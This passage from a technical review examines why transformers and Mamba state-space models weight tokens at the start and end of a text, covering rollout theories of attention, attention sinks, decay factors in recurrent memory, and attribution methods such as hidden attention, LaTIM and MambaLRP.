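| Layers | Density halfway through | Share of the first tenth | Share of the last tenth |
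|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 33% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 0.24 | 60% | 0.02% |
| 4 | 0.06 | 80% | 0.0005% |

Chowdhury also gives an exact formula for a text of $L$ tokens. The share of token $j$ at the last position is

$$\binom{L-1}{j-1}\sum_{k=0}^{L-j}\frac{(-1)^k}{(j+k)^H}\binom{L-j}{k}$$

For the first of three tokens after two layers, this comes to $1 - 2/4 + 1/9 = 0.611$, as in the matrix above.

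So far nothing favours recent words. That changes with the residual stream, which carries each position's own vector past the attention layer. Chowdhury replaces $M$ with $(1-\alpha)I + \alpha M$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\alpha$ is the weight on attention. In each layer, influence now either stays where it is or goes through one round of averaging. Expanding the product over $H$ layers gives

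$$\rho(x) = (1-\alpha)^H\,\delta(1-x) + \sum_{r=1}^{H}\binom{H}{r}\alpha^r(1-\alpha)^{H-r}\,\frac{(\ln 1/x)^{r-1}}{(r-1)!}$$

The first term represents influence that stayed on the final token through every layer, which produces a spike there. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 24 layers, the final token holds 8% of the influence, the first tenth of the text holds 43%, and the middle tenth holds just under 5%. The distribution is roughly U-shaped, but only the final token rises above the middle at the end. The rest of the last tenth holds only about 2%, less than the middle tenth. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the spike shrinks to 0.000006% and the U-shape disappears.

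Chowdhury tested the formula on Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer transformer, with random weights and an input of 2,048 tokens. For each token, Chowdhury measured the length of the gradient of the summed logits with respect to the token's embedding. These lengths had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the predicted profile, with $\alpha$ fitted. The profiles for untrained GPT-2 models with 12 and 24 layers had the same shape.

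The effect of training is less clear. In the pretrained Qwen2-0.5B, averaged over 200 documents, the U-shape remained and was deeper, with the ratio of peak to trough rising from about 100 to about 1,000. The spike on the last token had spread over the final 10–15% of the text. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, narrow peaks also appeared at the joins, so the trained model responds to content. In a separate run from random weights, the valley remained through the first 100 training steps.

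Chowdhury concludes that standard training does not overcome the valley created by the architecture. The measurements are consistent with that, but they don't rule out that training creates its own valley because the ends of a text are useful. The U-shape in a trained network may therefore have a different cause from the U-shape in an untrained one. Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks to retrieve a label from eight item–label pairs, and accuracy was U-shaped only when the training data favoured both the first and the last position.

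### The residual path and the three forces

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, use the same mixture, but let both the attention pattern and the mixing weight differ from layer to layer:

$$R^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_t)\,I + \lambda_t A^{(t)}, \qquad P^{(T)} = R^{(T)} R^{(T-1)} \cdots R^{(1)}$$

$A^{(t)}$ is the matrix of token-mixing weights for layer $t$, with each row summing to 1, and $\lambda_t$ is the weight on the attention branch. Setting every $\lambda_t$ to 1 gives the theory of Wu and colleagues. An older version of rollout, by Abnar and Zuidema, sets every $\lambda_t$ to 1/2.

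Their finite-depth results rest on one assumption, that attention shifts toward later tokens as the position moves later in the text. More exactly, for any cutoff $k$, a later position never gives more total weight to the first $k$ tokens than an earlier position does. Individual heads can easily violate this, but averages over heads and texts rarely do. In the averaged matrices from ten trained models, violations were tiny and occurred in at most 0.0001% of cases for one family of models and about 0.42% for the other.

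Under this assumption, the causal mask shifts influence towards the start. Let $m_i$ be the share of the first $k$ tokens in position $i$'s vector after some number of layers. This share is largest at early positions and smallest at the last position, $n$. The next layer replaces $m_n$ with a weighted average of $m_1, \dots, m_n$, none of which is smaller than $m_n$, so the last position's share cannot fall. This holds for every $k$ and every additional layer.

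The residual path has the opposite effect. A lower $\lambda_t$ keeps more of each position's own vector, which is the most recent one that position can attend to. Lowering $\lambda_t$ in any layer therefore never increases the share of the first $k$ tokens at the end. Unlike Chowdhury's formula, this result does not require uniform attention.

Positional encoding can also favour recent words. If the bonus it adds to attention scores never decreases from earlier to later tokens, it shifts weight towards later tokens in each layer, and the shift remains when the layers' attention matrices are multiplied together.

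The forces that pull influence towards the first and last words don't guarantee a U-shape, because the result depends on their strengths. Herasimchyk and colleagues give a counterexample with three tokens, in which the second token puts 99% of its weight on itself and the third puts 98% on the second. In a continuous version of the model with a total mixing of 2, the middle token has 84% of the influence, the first has 2% and the last has 14%.

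The mixing weights also settle the question of collapse. Under boundedness assumptions like those of Wu and colleagues, the outcome at infinite depth depends on the sum of all the weights:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\lambda_t < \infty \;\Rightarrow\; \text{no collapse}, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\lambda_t = \infty \;\Rightarrow\; \text{collapse onto the first token}$$

If $\lambda_t$ shrinks like $1/t^2$, the sum is finite and the last token keeps a positive share of the influence at any depth. If $\lambda_t$ stays at 0.1, or shrinks only like $1/t$, the first token's share approaches 100% as depth grows. A residual path alone is therefore not enough to prevent collapse.

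Real models have finitely many layers, so we can't use the theorem to place them on either side. In practice, it implies that total mixing matters more than the number of layers. With 36 layers and $\lambda = 0.05$, the last token keeps at least $0.95^{36}$, or 16%, of its own position's influence. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the part that remains at that position through all 36 layers is about one part in 70 billion.

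### ALiBi, RoPE and LayerNorm as sources of recency

ALiBi (attention with linear biases) is the simplest positional encoding to analyse. Before the softmax, it subtracts $m$ times the distance between the current token and the earlier one from each attention score, where the slope $m$ is fixed for each head. Each extra token of distance multiplies the weight by $e^{-m}$. At $m = 0.8$, which Wu and colleagues used in their experiments, the bias cuts the weight of a token ten positions back by a factor of about 3,000 relative to the current token.

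Over many layers the penalty is less severe than it looks. Every route from a word at distance $x$ covers the same total distance, so every route picks up the same penalty, $e^{-mx}$. But the number of routes grows with distance. Wu and colleagues show that, without a residual path, the word's cumulative share is proportional to

$$\binom{T-1+x}{x}\,e^{-mx}$$

up to constants, and that this expression peaks near $x^* = (T-1)/(e^m-1)$. With 24 layers and $m = 0.8$, the peak is 19 tokens back, and with $m = 0.1$ it is about 219 tokens back. A steeper slope moves the peak towards recent words and more layers move it towards the start. Attention that strongly favours the latest word in every single layer can thus, over the whole network, draw most on words some way back.

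RoPE (rotary positional encoding), the more common choice in recent models, splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The angle grows quickly with position for some pairs and very slowly for others. The angles affect the dot product of a query and a key only through their difference, so the score depends on the content of the two tokens and the distance between them.

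In the case Wu and colleagues cover in most detail, the model relies on RoPE's slowest-rotating pair of dimensions, which turns by an angle $\theta$ of about 1/10,000 of a radian per token. Attention weights then fall roughly as $e^{-c\,x^2\theta^2}$ with distance $x$. If the constant $c$ is 1, a distance of 1,000 tokens lowers the weight by only about 1%. RoPE therefore favours recent words much less than ALiBi does, and it also produced a smaller shift in the small networks that Wu and colleagues trained.

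RoPE should have no effect on the average profile in an untrained network. Chowdhury points out that random queries and keys have no preferred direction, so rotating them leaves the distribution of their dot products unchanged. With RoPE removed from the untrained Qwen2-0.5B, the profile had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the original. Any recency bias that RoPE produces must therefore come from learned queries and keys.

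LayerNorm, the rescaling step that most theories of this kind leave out, may also contribute to recency bias. According to the summary by Herasimchyk and colleagues, *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a simplified model with very long vectors, LayerNorm makes attention scores in the second layer favour recent tokens, with or without residual connections. The result covers only scores inside one layer, and how much it adds to the influence of recent words on the final output is still open.

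### The test against measured gradients

Herasimchyk and colleagues compared their rollout with gradients in ten trained transformers of 3 to 176 billion parameters. Five use ALiBi (Falcon-RW-7B, two MPT models and two BLOOM models). The other five use RoPE (three Qwen2.5 models, Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B), though SmolLM3 uses it only in some layers. They tested each model on 256-token texts from FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Wikipedia, for a total of 30 combinations of model and dataset.

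In each text, an input token's measured score is the length of the gradient of the predicted token's probability with respect to the input token's embedding. The raw scores are averaged over texts before the profile is scaled to sum to 1, so texts with large gradients count for more.

The predicted profile uses only quantities from the forward pass. To get $\lambda_t$, they compare the size of the residual stream before attention, $X_{t-1}$, with the attention output $a_t$ and the sum of the two, $X_t$:

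$$\lambda_t = \frac{\|X_t\| + \|a_t\| - \|X_{t-1}\|}{2\,\|X_t\|}$$

This is the attention branch's Shapley value as a share of the total. The Shapley value is the average of the branch's length alone and the length it adds to the residual stream. If the residual stream has length 10 and the attention output has length 2 at a right angle to it, $\lambda_t$ is 0.11. If the two point in opposite directions, $\lambda_t$ is 0.

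Herasimchyk and colleagues obtain the attention matrices differently for each model family. For ALiBi, they set all content-dependent scores to zero and keep only the mask and the fixed slopes. They can't do this for RoPE, because it encodes position by rotating the queries and keys. Instead, they measure how much each token contributes to the attention output, taking its value vector into account, and average this over the texts.

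They compare two profiles using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance influence would have to move to turn one profile into the other, divided by the longest distance in the text. Over the 30 settings, the mean was 0.09 for their rollout, 0.62 for the attention-only version and 0.60 for fixed mixing of 1/2. In a 256-token text, 0.09 means moving influence about 23 tokens on average, and 0.62 means about 158. The fit was closest for Falcon-RW-7B and MPT-30B, at 0.02, and worst for MPT-7B on DCLM-Baseline, at 0.19.

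However, the baselines are easy to beat. A flat profile, which assumes that position makes no difference, can't be further than about 0.5 from any other profile, and both baselines did worse than that. They did badly because they put nearly all influence at the start.

The theory fit worse overall on FineWeb-Edu when the mixing strength $\lambda_t$ was measured as the size of the attention output divided by the sum of the two branches' sizes. The mean distance was 0.24, against 0.10 with the Shapley formula. The fit was better for three of the five ALiBi models but much worse for all five RoPE models. The theory's close fit therefore depends on how mixing strength is defined, as well as on including a residual path.

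Three further checks address other doubts about the result. The first two measure the same distance under different conditions:

| Measured target | Adaptive mixing | Attention only | Fixed mixing of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, 256 tokens, all 30 settings (mean) | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Blank-out, 256 tokens, ten models (mean) | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Gradients, 2,048 tokens, RoPE models (range) | 0.04–0.12 | 0.67–0.76 | 0.55–0.74 |
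| Gradients, 2,048 tokens, ALiBi models (range) | 0.07–0.16 | 0.45–0.82 | 0.15–0.49 |

Blank-out replaces one token's embedding with zeros, leaves all positions unchanged, and records the absolute change in the logit of the predicted token. It takes no gradient, so saturation can't distort it the way it can distort gradients. The blank-out and gradient profiles were 0.06 apart on average, so the theory's error is not much larger than the difference between two reasonable measurements.

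On Wikipedia texts of 2,048 tokens, the measured profiles still peaked at both ends, though the peaks' heights varied between models. The adaptive rollout was still the closest match in every case, but only by a small margin for some ALiBi models. For BLOOM-7B1, its distance from the measured profile was 0.14, compared with 0.15 for fixed mixing. Herasimchyk and colleagues attribute the looser fit to the missing content scores, which matter more in longer texts.

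The last check is the most informative because it changes the models. In six of them, Herasimchyk and colleagues multiplied the output of every attention layer by 0.8 or 1.2. They predicted from quantities recorded beforehand that weaker attention would reduce the influence of the first 26 tokens and increase that of the last 26, and that stronger attention would do the reverse. All 24 measured changes went in the predicted direction, although four were too small to distinguish from zero.

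The predicted sizes were less accurate. In BLOOM-7B1 with attention at 0.8, the theory predicted a gain of 8.4 percentage points for the last 26 tokens, but the measured gain was 2.3. The prediction holds attention patterns fixed, whereas changing one layer's output also changes what later layers attend to. The residual path therefore seems to push influence towards recent words in trained models, but rollout overstates the effect.

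### What the theory leaves out

Chowdhury calls this work's claim of an architectural bias partly circular, because the mixing weights come from trained networks. For the ALiBi models, the mask, the slopes and the depth are design choices, but training determined $\lambda_t$. For the RoPE models, the attention matrices also retain the average effects of content, including any tendency to attend to particular kinds of word. A good fit for these models shows that rollout can combine the layers' contributions into the right overall profile, but not that the architecture alone would have produced that profile.

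Rahimi and colleagues found that positional profiles in four transformers stay much the same across texts and when the words are scrambled. The content of particular passages is therefore unlikely to cause these profiles, but a model could have learned a fixed preference for certain positions in training.

Both theories omit the feed-forward blocks, which change the size and direction of the vectors and so affect what later layers attend to. Rollout also leaves out each word's effect on where attention goes, whereas the measured gradients include it.

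Even a perfect prediction of influence would not be enough to predict success at a task. Models often do worse at finding facts in the middle of a long context, which is called the "lost-in-the-middle" effect. Lower influence in the middle would be a natural explanation, but Herasimchyk and colleagues leave that link to future work. A model can still attend strongly to one word in the middle when the text requires it, even if the average influence there is low.

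### Attention sinks and the first token

In trained transformers, many attention heads put most of their weight on an "attention sink", a token that seems to mean little and is usually the first in the text. In many models, the first token is a special marker that opens every text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B went to this marker in a typical prompt. About 80% of the model's heads gave it an average weight of at least 0.3.

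A head's output depends on value vectors as well as attention weights, so heavy attention to the first token is not direct evidence of primacy. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Gemma 7B that acts when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the opening marker. In their example, the marker had the smallest value vector and the apostrophe had the largest. Attending to the marker therefore adds almost nothing to the residual stream, which leaves the head effectively inactive.

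"Why do LLMs attend to the first token?" argues that attention sinks, tokens that draw a large share of attention, keep deep networks from mixing tokens too much. Repeated averaging makes the vectors at different positions more alike, until the model can no longer tell them apart. The researchers changed a single word in Gemma 7B's input, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through the layers. The change spread much more widely without the opening marker. Removing the marker may also have given the model an unfamiliar kind of input, which could account for some of the difference.

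If this account is right, sinks make attention weights suggest that the model relies on the start of the text far more than it does. Sinks may even increase the influence of recent words. In the terms of Herasimchyk and colleagues, a head that outputs almost nothing lowers $\lambda_t$, which leaves more influence at the end of the text.

Researchers disagree about where attention sinks come from. Wu and colleagues link them to the mask, since the first token is the only one that all others can attend to, directly or indirectly. Their theorems suggest that sinks should appear on the first token of the whole text even with a sliding window, and on every prefix token with a prefix mask. They cite experiments by Gu and colleagues that found both patterns. Chowdhury goes further and calls the geometry of causal averaging the true origin of sinks.

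The causal mask can explain why the first token is a convenient place for an attention sink, but the large weight a head puts there comes from training. In the uniform model, each layer gives the first token the same weight as every other visible token, and the first token gains an advantage only when the layers are multiplied together. The mask therefore doesn't explain why a single head would put 80% of its weight on one token.

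Primacy also doesn't seem to require attention sinks. The ALiBi matrices in the gradient test contain no content scores, so they can't represent a head that singles out the first token. The rollout built from them still came close to the measured profiles.

Whether sinks are inactive is also disputed. *BOS Summary* (2026), on models that process both images and text, cites recent work arguing that the sink carries structured, global information that affects the output. Under a causal mask, a marker in first position can't hold information about the words after it, because it can't attend to them. Its vector is the same for every text, although the attention it receives can vary. A high influence score on the marker therefore reflects this fixed vector, and an attribution profile that counts the marker as the first word will overstate how much the model draws on the opening of the text.

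## Theory of state-space models: why influence fades with distance

In a state-space layer, "Ilse" can influence the prediction after "with" only if some information about it remains in the memory after 41 updates. Each update in Mamba multiplies the stored values by decay factors, which are numbers between 0 and 1, so how much of the name is left depends on these factors.

### A product of decay factors

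Unrolled from an empty memory, the recurrence is a sum with one term per token:

$$h_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t}\left(\prod_{r=s+1}^{t} A_r\right)\Delta_s b_s(x_s)$$

The newest token enters at full strength, because no factors have reduced it yet. Mamba's $A_r$ is diagonal, so the numbers that make up the memory do not mix, and each is scaled by its own product of factors. If a number had the same factor $a$ at every token, a share $a^d$ of its contents would remain after $d$ more tokens, and its half-life, the distance at which half remains, would be $\ln 2/\ln(1/a)$.

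| Factor per token | Half-life in tokens | Left after 100 tokens | Left after 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.003% | practically nothing |
| 0.99 | 69 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 90% | 37% |

Small differences in the per-token decay factor compound over distance. After a thousand tokens, a factor of 0.99 leaves almost none of a word's contribution to the state, while a factor of 0.999 leaves more than a third.

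Mamba's factors change from token to token. Since $A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$, multiplying the factors amounts to adding up the values of $\Delta$:

$$\prod_{r=s+1}^{t} A_r = \exp\!\Big(A\sum_{r=s+1}^{t}\Delta_r\Big)$$

A word's remaining influence therefore depends on the total of $\Delta$ over the words since then, not directly on how many there were. A hundred words with $\Delta$ near zero can reduce it less than a single word with a large $\Delta$. *Sessa* (2026), which proposes a different architecture, calls a long run of tokens with $\Delta$ near zero a "preserve corridor". If a Mamba layer can't sustain one, influence decays exponentially with distance.

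Mamba's starting values make this harder. Wang and colleagues point out that the model initialises the entries of $A$ with negative integers. If $\Delta$ stays at 0.01, the half-life is 69 tokens for an entry of −1 and about 4 for an entry of −16.

### The recency theorem

Wang and colleagues turned this into a theorem about the influence score. For any earlier token $s$ and later token $t$ in one state-space layer,

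$$\left|\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x_s}\right| \le C\,e^{-\kappa(t-s)}, \qquad \kappa = \ln\frac{1}{A_{\max}}$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the largest decay factor in any part of the memory at any token. The right-hand side is the same as $C\,A_{\max}^{\,t-s}$.

The theorem assumes that the inputs come from a closed and bounded set, that $A_t$, $b_t$, $c_t$ and $\Delta_t$ are continuously differentiable, and that $A_t$ is diagonal with every entry strictly between 0 and 1. Only the last assumption is a real restriction, and it holds for Mamba and many related recurrent models. A second version of the theorem covers complex-valued factors. Wang and Xue had already proved exponential decay for layers whose $A$ does not depend on the input. The theorem shows that the exponential bound also holds with selection, where $A$ does depend on the input.

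A token can affect a later output in two ways, which the proof treats separately. It writes its own content into the memory, where every later factor shrinks it. It also sets $A_s$, which determines how much of the earlier text stays in the memory. In the lighthouse passage, "stove" could affect the output through what it adds or by erasing part of what "Ilse" left in the memory. The same later factors multiply both effects, so the same exponential bounds them.

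Mamba's blocks also contain a gate and a short convolution. Wang and colleagues argue that influence still fades with distance when these are included, because the gate affects only the constant $C$ and the convolution covers only a few neighbouring tokens.

However, the theorem gives only an upper bound, so actual influence can be lower than the curve. If $A_{\max}$ is 0.9999, the exponential part is still at 81% after 2,047 tokens, the greatest distance in Mamba-1.4B's training context. The constant $C$ also grows as $A_{\max}$ approaches 1, because it contains the term $A_{\max}/(1-A_{\max})$. The theorem therefore excludes very little within ordinary context lengths if a layer has even one slow-decaying part.

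A running average makes the same point:

$$h_t = \Big(1-\frac1t\Big)h_{t-1} + \frac1t\,x_t$$

From the second token on, every factor lies strictly between 0 and 1, as required, but every token has an influence of exactly $1/t$ on $h_t$, regardless of distance. No token's influence fades relative to another's, because the factors approach 1 as the text gets longer.

The first state-space models drew on a theory of memory called HiPPO, which divides the matrix $A$ by the elapsed time $t$ to weight the whole past evenly. According to Wang and colleagues, S4 and Mamba kept versions of HiPPO's matrix for initialisation but dropped the division by $t$. Without that division, the weighting falls exponentially with distance. The fading therefore results partly from this simplification of the original theory.

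Decay is also useful because factors below 1 keep the memory numerically stable in long texts. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that it also helps models handle texts longer than those in training without making ordinary prediction worse. *Mamba with Hierarchical Memory* (2026) explains that selection can make a transition leave the memory almost unchanged, but that the factors have to stay a small margin below 1 on average to keep the memory stable.

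### What stacking layers does

The theorem covers one layer, while Mamba-1.4B has 48. With several layers, information from "Ilse" can travel part of the way in one layer's memory and the rest in another's. If $L$ layers all have the same factor $a$, the number of ways to divide a distance $d$ among them gives a combined influence of

$$\binom{d+L-1}{L-1}\,a^d$$

This is the same expression as for ALiBi, with $a$ in place of $e^{-m}$, so a constant penalty per token has the same effect in both architectures.

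We can compare different depths fairly by multiplying each layer's output by $1-a$, so that its weights over a long text add up to 1. With $a = 0.9$, a single layer gives a token at distance 50 a weight of 0.05%. Three layers give it 0.68%, about 13 times as much. Because the total weight is fixed, recent tokens get less, and up to a distance of 12, three layers give each token less weight than one layer does.

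The average distance grows in proportion to depth, from 9 tokens for one layer to 27 for three and 432 for 48. The average distance is shorter in real models because the residual stream lets information skip each layer's recurrence. If only a tenth of the signal went through the recurrence in each of 48 layers, the average distance would be about 43 tokens.

Adding layers delays the decay but does not prevent it, because the binomial term grows only as a power of the distance, while $a^d$ shrinks exponentially. At a distance of 1,000 tokens, three layers with $a = 0.9$ carry thousands of times as much influence as one layer, but that influence is still practically zero.

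To see whether depth helps in practice, Wang and colleagues trained Mamba models with 16 to 72 layers and about 140 to 550 million parameters. With contexts of 2,048 tokens, moderate differences in depth had little effect on validation loss, but models with more than 48 layers did worse than those with 16. With 8,192 tokens, deeper models did better, which is expected if depth extends their reach. The gains levelled off between 32 and 48 layers, and performance declined at 64 and 72 layers.

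### Measured decay in Mamba and Pythia

Wang and colleagues also measured influence scores in Mamba models of several sizes. They plotted the logarithm of the score against distance and found a roughly straight line, so each extra token of distance reduces influence by about the same proportion. This pattern held at initialisation and throughout training. Since an untrained model has learned nothing about language, they conclude that the architecture, and not only the statistics of text, produces the recency bias.

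They then compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers that uses RoPE, at about 150 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The comparison is fairly well controlled, since Gu and Dao trained Mamba with the same data and tokenizer as Pythia. The influence scores measure how much each input token affects the last output token. Pythia's scores were U-shaped, high at the beginning and end of the text and low in the middle. In Mamba, the high scores were concentrated on the nearest tokens. Within the last 128 tokens, the ratio of Mamba's scores to Pythia's fell roughly exponentially with distance, so influence fades faster in Mamba even over short ranges. The same paper found related recency effects in needle retrieval and in tests with corrupted pixels.

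Some parts of the memory can last much longer than these averages suggest. Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, looked for them in Falcon Mamba 7B by multiplying the decay factors from the second token of a prompt to the last token before the question. They counted a channel as long-term memory if the product was at least 0.7 in more than 70% of its entries. Over 500 tokens, that requires a typical factor of about 0.9993. A small set of channels met this threshold, concentrated in certain layers, especially layer 17.

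The prompts were lists of short facts followed by a question about one of them. Airlangga and colleagues took the three layers with the most long-memory channels and set those channels' factors to zero at the first fact. Recall of the first fact dropped sharply, while the same intervention on randomly chosen channels had little effect. So the model uses the long-memory channels to carry early information.

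The influence score falls in a straight line on a logarithmic plot, but a sum of fast and slow decays should flatten at long distances, where only the slow ones remain. The slow channels may be too few to affect the score much until the distance is large. The two studies also used different models and measured different things, and a channel that rarely affects an average prediction can still be essential for recalling a name.

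Two recent studies of Mamba-3 found a similar mixture. *Rethinking Mamba-3 Integration Rules* (2026) measured each head's memory horizon, the reciprocal of its average decay per token, on passages from books. Some heads in early layers had horizons under two tokens, while others kept information far longer. In a 443-million-parameter model, the total decay over a passage reached 1,967 in the short-horizon heads, compared with 8.1 in the long-horizon ones.

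*Understanding the Inner Workings of a State-Space Foundation Model* (2026) examines a model of stock-market orders, so it measures distance in messages instead of words. In the layer it examines most closely, four of the eight heads had half-lives of 28 to 66 messages, and the other four lost a message's contribution within one step. In a copy with random weights, no head in that layer had a half-life above 10 messages, so the longer memory came from training. This is compatible with the results of Wang and colleagues. The architecture makes influence decay, but training can change the rate by a large factor.

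### Over-smoothing and polarisation

Factors near 1 preserve distant words, but Wang and colleagues argue that pushing all of them towards 1 would make the memory less informative. A memory that keeps almost everything changes little from one token to the next, much as a 30-day average barely moves from day to day. After many layers, the vectors at different positions may become hard to tell apart, a problem known as over-smoothing.

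Their theorem compares how much the memory states differ with how much the encoded tokens differ. If the decay factor and $\Delta_t$ never add up to more than 1, and the encoded values in each part of the memory include both signs or zero, then

$$\max_{t,s}\|h_t-h_s\|_\infty \le \left(1-A_{\min}^{T-1}\right)\max_{t,s}\|b_t(x_t)-b_s(x_s)\|_\infty$$

where $T$ is the length of the text and $A_{\min}$ is the smallest decay factor. The largest difference between memory states is therefore always smaller than the largest difference between encoded tokens.

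For long texts, the guaranteed shrinkage is usually negligible. With 2,048 tokens, the multiplier is 0.87 if the smallest factor is 0.999, but if the smallest factor is 0.9, the multiplier differs from 1 by less than $10^{-93}$. A single token with a small factor is enough to make the bound guarantee almost no shrinkage.

The better evidence comes from a trained 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba, in which Wang and colleagues measured the average squared distance between token vectors, relative to the vectors' size. The memory states were more alike than the encoded inputs in every block, and the outputs of deeper blocks became more alike still. In a Pythia model of the same size, the vectors became alike more slowly.

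Long memory and distinct representations therefore seem to need different decay factors. A layer could have both, but Wang and colleagues found that the largest and smallest factors differed by less than 0.5 in over 60% of Mamba's channels. Their remedy, polarisation, fixes the decay factor of one entry in each channel's memory at 1 and that of another at 0, and leaves the rest to be learned. The entry at 1 never decays, so it accumulates everything written to it, while the entry at 0 holds only the current token. To implement this in Mamba, they include 0 and −1,000 among the entries of $A$, which give factors of exactly 1 and practically 0.

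The test of polarisation used associative recall, in which a model reads a list of key–value pairs and must then give the value for each key. The sequences were 1,024 tokens long, and the scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Fixed factors | Layers | 64 pairs | 128 pairs | 256 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 98.4 | 81.8 | 36.0 |
| None | 4 | 99.2 | 82.1 | 33.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 99.8 | 94.7 | 56.4 |
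| 0 | 2 | 98.4 | 81.4 | 36.6 |
| 0 | 4 | 99.7 | 92.2 | 52.2 |
| 1 and 0 | 2 | 99.2 | 95.5 | 54.7 |
| 1 and 0 | 4 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 81.6 |

The entry fixed at 1, which never decays, helps a two-layer model a lot, which supports the idea that fading limits recall. The entry fixed at 0 does almost nothing with two layers but helps with four. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that it prevents over-smoothing. That interpretation is less secure, because over-smoothing should be mild after only four layers, and extra depth didn't hurt their language models until they had dozens of layers. Wang and colleagues also didn't report results for a four-layer model with only the entry at 1, so it isn't clear how much the entry at 0 adds to the best result.

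The recency theorem also no longer applies to a polarised layer, because it requires every factor to be below 1. But a sum that never decays still stores all earlier tokens in one number per channel, so they can interfere with one another. Even with both entries fixed and four layers, the model got almost a fifth of the answers wrong at 256 pairs.

### The recurrence as hidden attention

The unrolled sum also makes it possible to compare a state-space layer with attention directly. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, combined it with the step that reads the output from the memory and wrote the result as a weighted sum over earlier inputs:

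$$y_i = \sum_{j\le i}\tilde\alpha_{i,j}\,x_j, \qquad \tilde\alpha_{i,j} = C_i\Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i}\bar A_k\Big)\bar B_j$$

Here $\bar A_k$ is the decay matrix called $A_k$ above, $\bar B_j$ controls what the layer writes at token $j$, and $C_i$ controls what it reads at token $i$. The weights $\tilde\alpha_{i,j}$ form a matrix with zeros above the diagonal, as in causal attention. $C_i$ corresponds to the query and $\bar B_j$ to the key.

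The product in the middle has no counterpart in ordinary attention. In a transformer, the score between "with" and "Ilse" depends on the vectors at those two positions, and the words between them affect the weight only because all the weights must sum to one. In Mamba, every intervening word multiplies the weight by its own decay factor. A word can therefore reduce the weight on "Ilse" for all later positions, even if none of them draws on that word.

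There is also no softmax, so the weights in a row can be negative and need not sum to 1. Each channel has one matrix for every number in its memory, giving roughly a thousand times as many matrices as in a comparable transformer. Ali and colleagues averaged these matrices over all channels in each layer, then combined the layers by rollout. Another version uses gradients to make the scores specific to one output.

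They also reported that Mamba's attention layers smooth tokens less than a transformer's do, the opposite of what Wang and colleagues found. One group studied the attention matrices and the other studied the vectors of particular trained models, so the two groups may not have measured the same thing. It is still unclear which architecture smooths more.

Hidden attention reproduces the output of the recurrence exactly, but the recurrence is only one part of a Mamba block. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, extended the matrix to include the other parts:

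$$H = W'\,\tilde\alpha\,Z\,M$$

$M$ represents the short convolution, $Z$ the activation function after it, and $W'$ the gate. Adding one more matrix for normalisation extends the approach to Mamba-2, the type of layer in Zamba2. Wolf and colleagues found that the fuller matrices gave better attributions than the recurrence alone.

Even the full matrix is valid only for the text it was computed from, because its entries, like attention weights, depend on that text. If "Ilse" became "Ingrid", the entries would change along with the input, and the original matrix wouldn't predict the new output.

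### LaTIM and contributions between tokens

Averaging signed weights over thousands of channels can cancel large contributions. Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LATIM*, avoid this by keeping the contribution of token $j$ at position $i$ as a whole vector, $T_i(x_j)$, and carrying it through the gate and the final projection of the Mamba block. These vectors add up to the block's output:

$$y_i = \sum_{j\le i} T_i(x_j)$$

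They reduce each vector to a score only after that. The simplest score is the vector's length. Another, ALTI, measures how much smaller the output would be without that contribution, and ALTI-Logit traces the contributions through the layers to the logit of a particular token.

The obstacle is SiLU, the activation function applied after the convolution. The convolution mixes neighbouring tokens, and SiLU of a sum is not the sum of the separate SiLU values. LaTIM still applies SiLU to each token's part separately, which introduces an error. In a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters, this error rose from 0.21 in the first third of the layers to 0.57 in the last third. Retraining the model without the activation removed the error and barely changed translation quality, but the resulting scores are for the retrained model rather than the original.

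To test whether the scores are faithful, Pitorro and Treviso used a task with a known answer. They trained small models to repeat a string of 50 tokens, so each copied token should draw on the original token or its neighbors. They then measured how well each method ranked the correct pairs above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For Mamba-2, LaTIM's vector lengths scored 0.98 and hidden attention scored 0.79. For the original Mamba, the same two methods scored 0.88 and 0.84, and MambaLRP, a gradient-based method, scored 0.40.

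MambaLRP did better in a translation test, in which Pitorro and Treviso compared each method's scores with human judgements of which German and English words correspond. With the 370-million-parameter Mamba, MambaLRP had an error rate of 0.47. In their best layers, LaTIM had an error rate of 0.44 and hidden attention 0.85. ALTI-Logit, the version of LaTIM that covers all layers, had an error rate of 0.69. So LaTIM's advantage depends on choosing the right layer, which requires knowing the correct alignments.

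Pitorro and Treviso also applied LaTIM to a task in which Mamba-2 has to find the most frequent words in a passage. The contributions of repeated words decayed over time, which may be why the models counted them badly. This decay agrees with the recency theorem, although LaTIM's estimates of the contributions are approximate.

### Why Gradient × Input fails in Mamba

In a transformer, Gradient × Input does not preserve the total attribution through attention and LayerNorm. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) looks for equivalent problems in Mamba and identifies three components that break conservation, the property that the total stays unchanged.

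The SiLU activation is $y = x\,\sigma(x)$. Gradient × Input gives

$$x\,\frac{dy}{dx} = y + x^2\sigma'(x)$$

so the score is too large by $x^2\sigma'(x)$. For $x = 2$, the output is 1.76 but the score is 2.18. The remedy is to treat $\sigma(x)$ as a constant when computing the gradient.

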